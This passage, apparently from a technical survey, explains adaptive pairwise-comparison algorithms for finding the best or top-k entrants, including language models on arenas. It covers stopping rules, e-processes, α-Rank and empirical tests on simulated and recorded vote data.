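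The stopping rule is a likelihood-ratio test that compares how well the data fit the best matrix in which entrant i is the Condorcet winner with how well they fit the best matrix in which j is. Gharat and colleagues show that the logarithm of this ratio is the evidence against j minus the evidence against i. The evidence against an entrant is a sum over the opponents that have beaten it more than half the time. Each opponent contributes the number of games the two have played multiplied by the divergence d of the observed win rate from one half. The algorithm stops and names an entrant when its log ratio against every rival passes the threshold. This can happen even if the true matrix has a cycle, since one entrant may have less evidence against it than the others while still losing to some opponent more than half the time.

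In the second section's three-entrant example, entrant 1 beats the others 63% and 65% of the time. If play follows the best plan and results match the true rates, the evidence against entrants 2 and 3 grows by 0.0196 per comparison overall. The lower bound corresponds to total evidence of 3.2 at δ = 1%, but the algorithm would stop only after 1,850 comparisons, when its threshold is 36.

| Permitted error δ | Lower bound, in comparisons | Comparisons until the threshold | Ratio |
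|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 165 | 1,850 | 11 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,110 | 3,070 | 2.8 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 11,700 | 14,300 | 1.2 |

The threshold has to hold for every pair at every point where the algorithm might stop, which adds terms that barely depend on δ. As δ shrinks, ln(1/δ) outgrows these terms. Gharat and colleagues prove that the algorithm is optimal in this limit, meaning that its total cost divided by ln(1/δ) almost surely converges to the best possible value as δ tends to zero. At the error rates people use in practice, the extra terms account for most of the comparisons. A variant that samples in the same way but stops on confidence intervals had a lower total cost in their tests on arena data.

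### Models that differ in price

When some models cost more to query than others, Gharat and colleagues change the second step of the algorithm. They divide the divergence for each pair by the combined price of its two models, so the algorithm plans match-ups by evidence per unit of money. It needs the prices in advance. The stopping test stays the same, because the price of a comparison doesn't affect how much evidence it provides.

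The resulting plan divides the budget among pairs, so the algorithm has to convert it into shares of games by dividing each pair's share by its price per game and rescaling. In the second section's three-entrant example, where entrant 1 costs four times as much as the others, the best plan spends about 60% of the money on games between entrants 1 and 2, but these make up only 37% of the games. Without the conversion, the algorithm would play too many games between them.

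The best plan changes at a price ratio of about 3.5, where the two ways of ruling out entrant 3 cost the same and any mixture of them is optimal. The usual proofs for Track-and-Stop don't apply there because they assume a single best plan. Gharat and colleagues split the games equally among tied opponents and prove their result without that assumption. Near such a tie, the algorithm may switch between the two ways as its estimates change, but this does little harm because the worse one costs only slightly more.

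### Goldberger and Rudi's algorithm for the top k

Without a rating model, tracking the best plan for the top k is computationally hard, because the number of false matrices to check grows combinatorially with the size of the pool. Goldberger and Rudi assume a rating model such as Bradley–Terry. To their knowledge, theirs is the first algorithm shown to match the lower bound for top-k identification under such a model, including constants. It also accepts comparisons that return a margin, such as a difference in scores.

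The algorithm only has to rule out false ratings that swap an entrant in the top k with one outside it. Goldberger and Rudi call each such pair of entrants a boundary pair. There are k(n − k) of them, or 475 for the top 5 of 100. For each boundary pair, the algorithm needs to consider only the false ratings that are hardest to tell from the true ones. The two entrants are exactly tied in these ratings, except in cases at the edge of the allowed range.

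Goldberger and Rudi treat the search for the best plan as a game between two imaginary players. A designer divides the comparisons among all pairs. An adversary looks for the boundary pair that this division separates most slowly. Take the first section's A, B and C, rated 1600, 1500 and 1400, with k = 1. The boundary pairs are A–B and A–C. Suppose the designer starts with equal shares:

| Share of games: A–B, A–C, B–C | Evidence per game against a tie of A and B | Evidence per game against a tie of A and C |
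|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.019 | 0.074 |
| 77%, 12%, 11% | 0.033 | 0.033 |

If the games are split equally among the pairs, the adversary targets A–B. The designer responds by moving games to that pair until it can no longer raise the smaller of the two figures. The second row is approximately this equilibrium, which implies about 92 comparisons at δ = 5%, compared with 158 for equal shares. The equilibrium includes some B–C games because, under the Bradley–Terry model, they also give information about how B and C compare with A. Without that model, the best plan skips B–C games and takes 96 comparisons.

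An algorithm that doesn't know the ratings cannot solve this game in advance, and solving it afresh after every result would be slow. Goldberger and Rudi let both players improve by one small step per round:

1. Choose a pair by mixing the designer's current shares with a small amount of uniform sampling, then playing the pair that is furthest behind its accumulated target.
2. Refit the ratings by maximum likelihood, which gives a new estimate of the top k and its boundary pairs.
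3. Stop if the evidence passes the threshold.
4. Draw one boundary pair at random and find the closest false ratings that tie it.
5. Raise the designer's score for each pair by the evidence that a game between them would give against those false ratings, weighted by how much the adversary currently targets the boundary pair.
6. Lower the adversary's weight on the boundary pair in proportion to how easily the current shares already rule it out.

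The designer's share for a pair (a, b) is proportional to

exp(μ × accumulated score of (a, b))

where the step size μ is t^(−0.2) in Goldberger and Rudi's tests. Suppose the adversary keeps all its weight on A–B. With equal shares, one game between A and B gives 0.040 of evidence against a tie, while A–C and B–C each give less than 0.009. If these amounts stayed the same for 100 rounds, the accumulated scores would be 4.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and μ would be 0.40. The share of A–B would then have risen from 33% to 63%. In the actual algorithm, the adversary would start to target A–C once the designer neglected C.

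Using one random boundary pair per round keeps the computation manageable. Finding the closest false ratings takes on the order of n² steps for each pair, so a full update for the top 5 of 100 would take 475 times as long. A single draw gives a noisy estimate of the full update, but the estimate is correct on average and the noise averages out over many rounds. The uniform part of the sampling shrinks like t^(−1/3) and accounts for about 330 comparisons in the first 3,200 rounds, so the algorithm does not need a long period of uniform sampling even when the pool is large.

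The threshold that the evidence must exceed for every boundary pair is

ln(1/δ) + (λ/2)‖θ̂‖² + ½ ln det(I + (σ²/λ)V)

Here θ̂ is the list of estimated ratings in logits, centred on zero, and V is the matrix of who has played whom, which MaxIn-Elo also uses. For Bradley–Terry, σ² is ¼. λ is any positive constant. The second term penalises a wide spread of ratings. The third grows roughly as the number of ratings the algorithm has to learn times the logarithm of the number of games.

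Only the first term depends directly on δ, and in a large pool it is a small part of the total. In one of Goldberger and Rudi's test pools, neighbouring entrants are 0.1 logits apart, or 17 Elo points. The table gives the threshold at δ = 1% when the games are spread evenly and λ is chosen to minimize the threshold.

| Entrants | Games so far | ln(1/δ) | Whole threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 4.6 | 27 |
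| 100 | 100,000 | 4.6 | 470 |

The theorem states that the expected number of comparisons, divided by ln(1/δ), tends to the smallest possible value as δ tends to zero. In the pool of 100, ln(1/δ) would have to grow about a hundredfold to match the rest of the threshold, which means a δ of around 10⁻²⁰⁰. Goldberger and Rudi call the threshold at moderate δ the main weakness of their algorithm. In some of their simulated pools, existing algorithms outperform even an oracle that knows the best plan from the start but uses this threshold to decide when to stop.

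Optimality also depends on the rating model. If the true matrix of win probabilities has cycles, the top k under the fitted ratings may not be the best entrants under any other definition, and δ does not account for this error. If the entrants ranked k and k + 1 are exactly tied, the guarantee does not apply because there is no single top k.

### A running bet as a stopping rule

An e-process also gives a stopping rule that stays valid when the results are checked repeatedly, and it is easier to understand than a likelihood-ratio threshold. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against a null hypothesis, such as "A is no better than B". The odds are fair if A and B are equally good, so the gambler cannot make money on average while the null hypothesis is true. A large fortune is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

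Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, write the update after each comparison as

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(y − ½))

leaving out a correction they add for their choice of prompts. Here y is 1 if A wins and 0 if B does. The bet λ may depend on earlier results but not on the one it is about to settle. With λ = 1.2, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.6 and a loss multiplies it by 0.4. If A wins half the time, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and if A wins less often it is below 1.

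By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, suppose the gambler plans to quit on reaching 20 units. Under the null hypothesis, the gambler's average final wealth cannot exceed the one unit they started with. If q is the probability of quitting with at least 20 units, those outcomes contribute at least 20q to the average, so q is at most 1/20. For an error rate of 5%, the evaluator can therefore check the wealth after every game and stop when it reaches 20.

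A wins nine of the ten games below. The last column is the p-value of an ordinary one-sided test computed at that point, which is the probability that an entrant no better than B would do at least as well.

| Game | Winner | Wealth | Ordinary p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.60 | 50% |
| 2 | A | 2.56 | 25% |
| 3 | B | 1.02 | 50% |
| 4 | A | 1.64 | 31% |
| 5 | A | 2.62 | 19% |
| 6 | A | 4.19 | 11% |
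| 7 | A | 6.71 | 6.3% |
| 8 | A | 10.7 | 3.5% |
| 9 | A | 17.2 | 2.0% |
| 10 | A | 27.5 | 1.1% |

An evaluator who watched the ordinary p-value would stop after game 8, but because of the earlier looks the error rate would no longer be 5%. The wealth passes 20 at game 10, and the evaluator can declare a result then or continue without losing the 5% guarantee.

The size of the bet affects how fast the wealth grows but not whether the test is valid. The best bet for a true win rate p is λ = 4(p − ½). If A leads by 100 Elo points and wins 64% of the time, this bet multiplies the wealth by 1.28 after a win and by 0.72 after a loss. The logarithms of these factors are 0.247 and −0.329, the same amounts of evidence that each win and loss added in the second section. The log-wealth grows by 0.040 per game on average and reaches ln 20 after about 75 games, which matches the lower bound. With the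 bolder bet in the table, the wealth for this pair shrinks by about 3% per game in the long run, and the gambler usually goes broke despite backing the better entrant.

Since the win rate is unknown, the bet has to adapt. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues estimate the win rate from earlier judgements and cap the bet so that a single loss cannot wipe out the wealth. Khosravi and Huo split the starting unit of wealth among five gamblers, who stake 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50% of their capital each time. Against a 100-point gap, the wealth of the gambler who stakes 25% grows almost as fast as possible. Even if the other four lose everything, the average wealth is a fifth of that gambler's, so that gambler needs to reach 100 instead of 20, which takes about 117 games instead of 75.

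To find out which of two entrants is better, the evaluator runs one e-process in each direction and stops when either reaches 1/α. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use this test inside an ordinary sorting algorithm. For each pair of models the algorithm compares, the test collects human judgements until one model wins. Merge sort needs at most 69 of these comparisons for 20 models, out of 190 possible pairs. The method also favours prompts that are likely to separate the two models, and multiplies each change in wealth by a correction for this choice of prompts. Its error guarantee covers the individual comparisons, so if there is a cycle among the models, the final order can still depend on which pairs were compared.

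### Rankings that are valid at any time

An e-process remains valid when an algorithm uses past results to choose the next pair, because each game's multiplier averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds a complete ranking method, SERPANT, on this property. SERPANT keeps e-processes for the pairs of models and chooses match-ups in a tournament-like way, focusing on the models that are hardest and most important to tell apart. Throughout the evaluation, it controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of making even one false claim. An evaluator can therefore publish claims while votes are still arriving, and can stop when the money runs out without invalidating them. Goldberger and Rudi's δ, by contrast, covers only the final top k, and an evaluator who stops before the threshold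 has no guaranteed answer.

Making many claims at once requires stronger evidence for each one. Khosravi and Huo explain that Gu and colleagues divide α equally among all ordered pairs of models. With 20 models there are 380 such pairs, so at α = 5% the wealth for a pair has to reach 7,600 instead of 20. Because wealth grows exponentially, this only triples the number of games. With the best bet, confirming a 100-point gap takes about 225 games instead of 75. With 100 models, the threshold is 198,000, and a pair needs about four times as many games as it would if it were the only one tested.

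SERPANT then extends its claims by transitivity. If it finds that A is better than B and B is better than C, it concludes that A is better than C without any games between them. In a pool of 20, claims about the 19 pairs of neighbours in the ranking would be enough to order all 190 pairs. But neighbours are usually the closest in strength and need the most games to separate, so the evaluation is likely to end with a partial order in which some models remain unranked against each other. Inferring results by transitivity also requires the models to have a true order. Gu and colleagues extend the method to finding the top k.

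Khosravi and Huo use transitivity earlier, when they set the thresholds. Their method lists every possible ordering of the models, including ties. For each ordering, it averages the wealth of all bets on claims that are false under that ordering, and it rejects the ordering when the average reaches 1/α. It then reports the claims that hold in every remaining ordering. With three models and α = 5%, dividing α equally among the six ordered pairs requires a wealth of 120 for each claim. If the wealth for A over B, A over C and B over C grows equally, testing whole orderings certifies all three claims when each reaches 80. The number of orderings rises from 13 for three models to 545,835 for eight, so larger pools need integer programming or a shortcut that may certify fewer claims. The guarantee requires scores for every model still under evaluation on the same randomly ordered benchmark items,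 so it doesn't cover games between pairs that an algorithm selects.

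## Simulated tournaments with known win rates

In a simulated tournament, the experimenter sets the win rate for each pair of entrants, such as A beating B 64% of the time, and a computer draws each game's result at random using those rates. The experimenter knows which entrant is best, so they can count how often an algorithm finds it and how many games that takes. The win rates may be invented or measured between real programs.

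### MaxIn-Elo on thirteen games

Yan and colleagues tested their algorithms on 13 matrices. One has four entrants, and the other twelve come from a collection that Czarnecki and colleagues released in 2020, in which the entrants are policies, or fixed ways of playing a game. Yan and colleagues tested MaxIn-Elo on the seven matrices that have a Condorcet winner and no cycles. They tested MaxIn-mElo, the version that adds a vector of cyclic strengths to each rating, on the six that contain cycles or exact ties.

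They ran each test with five random seeds and reported cumulative regret and reciprocal rank. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the place that the algorithm's ratings give to the truly best entrant, so it is 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. There were five rival methods:

- Random sampling is another name for uniform sampling.
- DBGD is Yue and Joachims' algorithm for tuning a search engine. Here there are no weights to tune, so it keeps the current winner and draws a random opponent.
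- RG-UCB draws pairs at random from those whose order is still uncertain.
- α-IG plays the game that it expects to reveal most about a ranking called α-Rank.
- MaxInP chooses pairs as MaxIn-Elo does but refits the ratings after every game.

The table gives the results on the twelve larger games. A top set is the smallest group whose members each beat everyone outside it more than half the time. If a top set has only one member, that member is a Condorcet winner.

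| Game | Entrants | Size of top set | Average reciprocal rank reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo game, and two variants with slight noise | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangular game | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Elo game with the most noise | 100 | 1 | 0.8 |
| "Transitive game" | 100 | 1 | 0.6 |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft) | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Hex on a 3×3 board | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 5,3-Blotto | 21 | 18 | 1 |
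| Kuhn poker | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| Blotto | 100 | 99 | below 1 |

MaxIn-Elo had clearly lower regret than every rival on five of the six larger games without cycles. The exception was the Triangular game, where the stronger policy always wins. DBGD can find the best policy quickly there, because the best policy permanently replaces the current winner the first time it is drawn as the opponent, which takes about 100 games on average. Its regret is still large because it keeps drawing random opponents. MaxIn-mElo had the lowest regret and the highest reciprocal rank on all six remaining games. MaxInP was at a disadvantage on those because it had only one rating per entrant, while the other methods used mElo.

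A score of 0.6 on the Transitive game means that the algorithm often missed the best entrant. Yan and colleagues infer that the best entrant never ranked below second. One first place and four second places would average 0.6, but so would two first places and three third places. Similarly, a score of 0.8 could come from four correct runs and one in which the best entrant finished near the bottom.

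For Blotto, a game of dividing soldiers among battlefields, Yan and colleagues suggest that the failure occurred because nearly every policy belongs to the top set and because mElo's vectors only approximate the cycles. The size of the top set cannot be the whole explanation, because MaxIn-mElo succeeded in Kuhn poker, where all 64 policies belong to the top set.

### Settings chosen by the reported score

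Yan and colleagues tried a grid of settings for each algorithm and, for each seed, kept the settings with the best reciprocal rank. This favours algorithms with more settings to try. MaxIn-Elo had 70 combinations of step size and γ, the number that controls how many entrants stay in contention. MaxInP had ten values of γ, while random sampling, DBGD and RG-UCB had seven step sizes each.

If the settings made no difference and every run had a 5% chance of ranking the best entrant first, at least one of seven independent runs would succeed 30% of the time, at least one of ten 40% and at least one of seventy 97%. Runs with the same seed are not independent, so the actual advantage of trying more settings was probably smaller, but the reported scores do not separate it from the algorithm's merit.

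Keeping the runs with the best reciprocal rank also affects the regret curves, because it favours runs in which an early commitment turned out well. On the Elo game, MaxIn-Elo's regret stopped growing after about 500 games, or ten appearances per entrant on average. Regret stops growing once the best entrant is the only one left. Telling apart two entrants with a 200-point gap takes about 21 games at δ = 5%, so the algorithm must have dropped many entrants on weak evidence.

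Yan and colleagues also varied γ alone, which gives better evidence about how the algorithm behaves. On the Elo game, its three noisy variants and the Triangular game, γ = 0.6 worked best, and MaxIn-Elo picked the wrong entrant at γ = 0.4. But on the Transitive game, 0.4 worked best. A developer with a new pool does not know the win rates, so they could not tell which value is safe. Finding several top entrants needed a larger γ, about 1 on the Elo game, because a small γ drops the runners-up too soon.

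### RG-UCB and α-Rank

RG-UCB did poorly in these tests partly because it solves a larger problem. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* to estimate α-Rank, a score that still works when wins form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

α-Rank borrows a model from evolutionary biology. Imagine a population whose members all play like one entrant. At each step, a newcomer who plays like some other entrant appears, with each of the others equally likely. If the newcomer's entrant beats the current one more than half the time, it takes over with probability 1 − ε, where ε is tiny. If it usually loses, it takes over with probability ε, and if the two are even, with probability ½. An entrant's α-Rank score is the share of time the population spends playing like it in the long run.

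Here is the four-entrant game from the tests above, which its designers call "2 Good, 2 Bad", with scores for ε = 0.01:

| | Against G1 | Against G2 | Against B1 | Against B2 | α-Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | – | 45% | 100% | 100% | 1.9% |
| G2 | 55% | – | 100% | 100% | 97.1% |
| B1 | 0% | 0% | – | 50% | 0.5% |
| B2 | 0% | 0% | 50% | – | 0.5% |

As ε shrinks to zero, G2's α-Rank score goes to 1 and the other entrants' scores go to 0. This happens whenever there is a Condorcet winner, so α-Rank then doesn't rank the other entrants. In rock-paper-scissors, each entrant scores a third. Adding a second copy of C raises B's score to 40% and leaves A and each copy of C with 20%, so copies distort α-Rank as they distort Elo.

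When ε is tiny, α-Rank depends only on who beats whom, not on the margins. RG-UCB therefore keeps a confidence interval for each win rate, settles a comparison when its two intervals no longer overlap, and stops when every comparison is settled. If no comparison is an exact tie, the resulting α-Rank is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

Settling every comparison takes far more games than finding the best entrant. With 100 entrants spaced 17 Elo points apart, showing that the best entrant is better than each of the other 99 takes about 4,300 games at δ = 5%, to leading order. Ordering all 4,950 pairs, each at the same δ, takes nearly 400,000. An algorithm that assumed that a true order exists and settled only the 99 pairs of neighbours would still need about 240,000.

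Rowland and colleagues ran into this problem with a matrix of ten agents trained to play simulated soccer. They treated the two sides of a match as separate players. RG-UCB had to find out which agent in each of the 45 pairs does better against each of the ten possible opponents, separately for each side. That makes 900 comparisons, and the versions of RG-UCB with a guarantee used up the budget of 100,000 games without settling them all.

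Stricter error limits made the results worse under this budget. One version of RG-UCB picks an unsettled comparison and plays it until it is settled. With a small δ, it used most of its games on a few near-ties and got many of the remaining comparisons wrong. A larger δ let it leave each comparison sooner, and it made fewer errors overall.

Rowland and colleagues also tried treating a comparison as settled while its intervals still overlapped slightly. This cut the number of games about tenfold on small random matrices but gave up the guarantee. Known symmetry can also reduce the number of games. When A's win rate against B fixes B's rate against A, every game counts toward both estimates, and an entrant's result against itself needs no games. In a game with two strategies per player, using symmetry reduced the number of samples from 244 to 20.

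### α-IG

Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, estimate the same score but ignore comparisons that cannot change it. Their algorithm, α-IG, chooses each game as follows:

1. Keep a probability distribution over every entry of the win matrix.
2. For each pairing, imagine a result and update the distribution as if it had happened.
3. Draw many matrices from the updated distribution, compute the α-Rank of each, and measure how much the answers vary.
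4. Play the pairing whose imagined results leave the least variation on average.

In the 2 Good, 2 Bad game, only the order of G1 and G2 matters. They are 35 Elo points apart, so ordering them takes about 600 games at δ = 5%. B1 and B2 are exactly even, so RG-UCB can never determine their order. Rashid and colleagues found that RG-UCB divided its games between the two pairs, while α-IG concentrated on G1 and G2. The two methods differed little in final accuracy in such a small game.

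The difference was clear in a larger game with three good entrants and five bad ones. The good entrants form a cycle in which each beats the next 55% of the time. They always beat the bad entrants, who win half their games against each other. Once an algorithm has settled the one-sided pairings, 13 pairs remain uncertain, and only the three among the good entrants affect α-Rank. An algorithm that draws evenly from the uncertain pairs wastes ten of every 13 games on pairs of bad entrants.

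Rashid and colleagues then gave both algorithms some knowledge of the matrix, including that the entries within each block are equal, except among the good entrants. α-IG's lead grew, but a developer seldom knows in advance which entrants are in the weak group.

Their main measure of error was also internal to the algorithm. It is 1 minus the probability that the algorithm's distribution gives to its most probable ranking. In the four-entrant game, they also measured error against the true ranking, and both errors fell together.

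α-IG's computing cost limits it to small pools. With four entrants it considers 16 matrix entries, ten imagined results for each and 500 sampled matrices for each result, so it computes α-Rank 80,000 times to choose one game. With 100 entrants and the same settings, that would be 50 million times. Rashid and colleagues argue that this is worthwhile when games are slow, since a game of chess between programs can take 40 minutes and a game of Dota 2 up to two hours. Yan and colleagues ran α-IG only on the four-entrant game, where MaxIn-Elo learned faster and had regret close to zero. That comparison depends on how they rated the entrants, because a 100% win rate implies an infinite gap under Bradley–Terry.

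### How long algorithms with a guarantee take to stop

Goldberger and Rudi measured something the other tests left out, the number of comparisons an algorithm makes before it stops with a guaranteed answer. They ran their top-k algorithm 100 times on each simulated pool with δ = 1%, and compared its average stopping time with those of SEEKS, a variant called SEEKS-v2, and Active Ranking. They varied the number of entrants with k fixed at 5, and varied k with 100 entrants. Their own algorithm kept the same settings throughout. They used three kinds of pool:

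| Pool | How the win rates arise | Result for the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | Bradley–Terry, with ratings drawn evenly from a range of 1,740 Elo points | Stops sooner than all the others at every size and every k |
| Equal spacing | Bradley–Terry, with neighbours 17 points apart | Stopping time grows with the pool, while that of SEEKS does not |
| No ratings | A random matrix with strong transitivity that no set of ratings reproduces | Competitive, but its stopping time also grows with the pool |

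In the random pools, every algorithm takes longer as the pool grows, because more entrants share the same rating range. Neighbours are 83 points apart on average in a pool of 20 and 17 points apart in a pool of 100, and the smaller gap takes about 23 times as many games to resolve. Goldberger and Rudi discarded pools in which the fifth and sixth entrants were less than 3.5 points apart, since separating those two alone would take over 90,000 games. This removed about 18% of the pools of 100, so the averages leave out the hardest cases.

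With equal spacing, new entrants join at the ends of the scale, where they are easy to place. The number of games SEEKS needs depends on the sum of 1/Δ², which rises by only about 7% when a pool grows from 20 to 100 entrants. The new algorithm's stopping threshold includes a penalty for the sum of squared ratings (in logits), which rises from 7 to 833 over the same growth. An oracle that knew the best proportions of games from the start took almost as long as the algorithm, so the delay comes from the threshold rather than poor match-ups. When Goldberger and Rudi made δ much smaller, the penalty mattered less and their algorithm overtook the others.

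With 100 entrants, the two kinds of Bradley–Terry pool have about the same spread of ratings, so the penalty is about the same. They differ in the rating gap between fifth and sixth place, which is always 17 points with equal spacing but can be as small as 3.5 points in a random pool. Pools with small gaps account for most of the average stopping time, and the new algorithm's efficient match-ups save the most games in those pools.

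Every algorithm returned the correct top k in every run. The runs on any one pool are weak evidence about δ, since an algorithm with a true error rate of 1% would make no mistakes in 100 runs 37% of the time. But the lack of errors across all the pools suggests that the thresholds are stricter than necessary. The algorithms also made no errors on the pools without ratings, which the new algorithm's guarantee does not cover. Those pools still have a true order, and none of the three kinds of pool contains a cycle.

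### What a fixed win matrix leaves out

These experiments can show which algorithm is faster if real results behave like the simulated ones, with independent games and constant win rates.

Constant win rates favour algorithms that rely on old results, such as MaxIn-Elo, whose rating steps shrink over time. An entrant that improves after the algorithm drops it may get no more games, so its improvement would go undetected. None of Yan and colleagues' tests covers this case.

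Simulations that draw each game independently miss the effect of judges who vote consistently. Suppose ten people each compare two equally good models 20 times, and each person votes the same way every time. Half of all people prefer A and half prefer B. In about a third of such panels, at least seven judges agree, so the 200 votes split 70%–30% or wider. If the votes were independent, a split that wide would be almost impossible. A stopping rule that assumes independence would declare a winner in at least a third of these panels, even with δ set at 5%.

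A simulation also needs a definition of the best entrant to score an algorithm's answer. For the games with cycles, Yan and colleagues chose the entrant with the highest mElo rating, which is the quantity MaxIn-mElo estimates. Other definitions can give other winners. In the first section's table of X, Y and Z, RG-UCB would look for X, which has an α-Rank score of 1, while Active Ranking would look for Y. Simulated games can measure how quickly each algorithm finds the best entrant by its own definition, but not which definition a developer should use.

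## Tests on real comparisons between models

Recorded evaluations let researchers test algorithms on real results without running new comparisons. When an algorithm selects a match-up, the experimenter draws the result from the record. The recorded results keep features that invented win rates often lack, such as cycles and large groups of near-ties. But nobody knows which entrant is truly best, so each study needs a substitute for the correct answer.

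| Study | Where the results come from | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lanctot and colleagues | Scores drawn from the recorded mean and spread of eight players on 57 Atari games | The ranking that disagrees least with the 57 games' own rankings |
| Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | Recorded preferences between language models' answers | Agreement with all the preferences in the record |
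| Gharat and colleagues | Results drawn at the win rates measured on Chatbot Arena | The model that beats all the others at those rates |

Only Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues replay individual judgements. The other two studies draw independent results from recorded averages, so they leave out the effect of judges who vote consistently.

### Elo against other ranking rules

Lanctot and colleagues study entrants that face many different tasks. In each round, a method picks a task and two entrants, receives one score for each, and reports a ranking of all the entrants. The error for the top three of eight entrants is a weighted average. The share of the true top three missing from the reported top three has a weight of 5/7, and the share of pairs among the true top three in the wrong order has a weight of 2/7. When the whole ranking matters, the error is the share of all pairs in the wrong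 order. They average the error over 10,000 rounds, so a method that is completely wrong for 90 rounds and right in the rest scores 0.009.

The synthetic tests by Lanctot and colleagues have 50 tasks, each with its own ranking of the eight entrants. These rankings are noisy copies of a hidden true ranking, with the noise set by a parameter φ. Each additional pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by φ. At φ = 0.3, a typical task ranking has about three of the 28 pairs in the wrong order, and at φ = 0.6 about seven. For Atari, they used published results for a random player, a human expert and several learning agents.

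| Method | Synthetic, φ = 0.3, top three | Synthetic, φ = 0.6, top three | Atari, top three | Atari, whole ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 | 0.260 |
| Elo, refitted to all results | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| KemenyEl | 0.017 | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| Proportional representation | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.014 |

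Ranking by average score did very well on the synthetic data, where every task draws its scores from the same range. On Atari, it misordered about seven of the 28 pairs on average. Lanctot and colleagues rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 100, but a single exceptional score then pushes the game's other scores towards zero, and the average depends on a few games with huge margins.

Elo uses only which entrant scored higher, so the size of the margin cannot distort its ratings. With uniform sampling, refitted Elo was close to the best method on the easier synthetic data. On Atari, it came fifth of 16 methods at identifying the top three entrants and third at ranking all of them. Lanctot and colleagues call it a consistently reliable choice.

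Soft Condorcet Optimization had lower error than Elo on Atari. Lanctot and colleagues describe the advantage as twofold, though Elo's error was 1.7 times as large for the top three and 1.35 times as large for the whole ranking. Like Elo, the method gives each entrant a rating, but it fits the ratings by gradient descent on a smoothed count of the results that contradict them. If a Condorcet winner exists, the best-fitting ratings put it first. Elo's refit gives an upset more weight the larger the rating gap it contradicts, so a few large upsets can move a rating a long way.

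Part of Soft Condorcet Optimization's advantage over Elo on Atari comes from how the correct ranking is defined. It is the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise orderings in the 57 games, and Soft Condorcet Optimization minimises a smoothed version of that count. Elo had the lower error on the synthetic data, where the true ranking does not depend on any such rule.

KemenyEl is the dueling-bandit method in the comparison. It estimates the noise in each pair's results and reports the ranking that contradicts the fewest estimated preferences, known as the Kemeny ranking. It did worse than Elo on the synthetic data but better for the top three on Atari, where the true ranking is defined by the same rule. Lanctot and colleagues gave KemenyEl pairs drawn uniformly at random, so its results measure how well it turns comparisons into a ranking and provide no evidence about the value of adaptive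 sampling.

Few of the other methods are a better test of adaptive sampling. An ordinary bandit that favoured entrants with high average scores did as badly as plain averaging at finding the Atari top three. Nash averaging treats evaluation as a game in which one player picks entrants and an opponent picks tasks, preferring those on which the entrants score poorly. The sampling therefore drifted towards unrepresentative tasks, and the top-three error at φ = 0.6 was 0.285.

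Proportional representation had the lowest error at φ = 0.6. It looks for a small set of tasks that represents the rest and samples mostly from that set. But its best setting kept all 50 tasks, so it sampled them uniformly. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that its advantage may come from averaging each entrant's scores within each task before ranking. When they made it drop more than half of the Atari games, its top-three error rose from 0.045 to 0.123.

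Lanctot and colleagues also added eight clones to the synthetic pool and measured the error on the original eight entrants. Elo's top-three error at φ = 0.3 rose from 0.009 to 0.017. The error of Ranked Pairs, a voting rule whose winner does not change when clones enter an election, rose from 0.020 to 0.039. That guarantee applies to complete ballots, and here the 10,000 rounds were spread over 120 pairs instead of 28.

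### Sorting models with recorded votes

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues mainly test adaptive choice of pairs, using the sorting algorithm quicksort to pick the match-ups. Quicksort takes one model as a pivot, compares every other model with it, splits the pool into those above and those below, and repeats this in each part. Their e-process test decides each comparison.

The tests used three datasets: one from LMArena with 140,000 human votes, a smaller one from Chatbot Arena called PPE with 16,000, and UltraFeedback with 63,000 preferences. Each test included only models that had all been compared with one another, which left 46 models in LMArena, 19 in PPE and 17 in UltraFeedback.

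The tests score a ranking by agreement, the share of votes in each pair that went to the higher-ranked model, averaged over all pairs. A random order scores 50%. On LMArena, even picking the majority's favourite separately for every pair scores only 63.7%, and cycles may prevent any single ranking from reaching that. The 63.7% is also partly due to chance, because with about 90 votes per pair, the majority share between two equally good models is 54% on average.

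Each cell below gives the agreement, followed by the share of the record's votes that the method used.

| Method | LMArena | PPE | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Ranking | 59.8%, 72.9% | 57.4%, 51.8% | 65.4%, 64.8% |
| Quicksort, 5% error per comparison, random prompts | 62.0%, 15.6% | 58.7%, 28.4% | 75.0%, 14.5% |
| Quicksort, adaptive error, random prompts | 61.3%, 13.4% | 58.6%, 27.1% | 74.8%, 11.9% |
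| Quicksort, adaptive error, chosen prompts | 61.0%, 9.7% | 59.3%, 21.8% | 74.7%, 6.8% |
| Bradley–Terry fit | 62.6%, 100% | 59.8%, 100% | 75.0%, 100% |

On LMArena, the full method's ranking improved on a random order by 87% as much as a Bradley–Terry fit to every vote did. Heckel and colleagues' Active Ranking used more than seven times as many votes and did worse. It relies on average win rates, which are very similar for models ranked next to each other in a pool of 46.

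Most of the saving in votes comes from comparing only some of the pairs. Quicksort compares on average about 230 of the 1,035 pairs of 46 models, or 22%. If every pair had the same number of votes, it would use at most 22% of the recorded votes even without stopping early. Early stopping reduces the share to 15.6%.

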